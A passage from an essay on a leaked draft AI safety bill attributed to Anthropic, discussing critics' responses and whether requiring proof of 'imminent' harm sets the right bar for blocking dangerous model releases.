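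The government would therefore have to prove danger, and without that proof the release would go ahead. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the rival in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would also override many state laws, he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic called its proposals sensible but promised a revision after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

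There is a case for making officials prove their claims in court. It protects companies and their customers from a government acting on speculation or a grudge, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state must justify restrictions. The bill's threshold for harm is also low, since 50 serious injuries is far from an existential catastrophe.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the harm be "imminent". Suppose a model had a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people in the next ten years. The expected loss would be eight million lives, but a judge might well decide that nothing was imminent and allow the release. The same judge could block a model that would probably help someone kill 60 people next month. Under Price's principle, the bar for blocking the first model should be lower.
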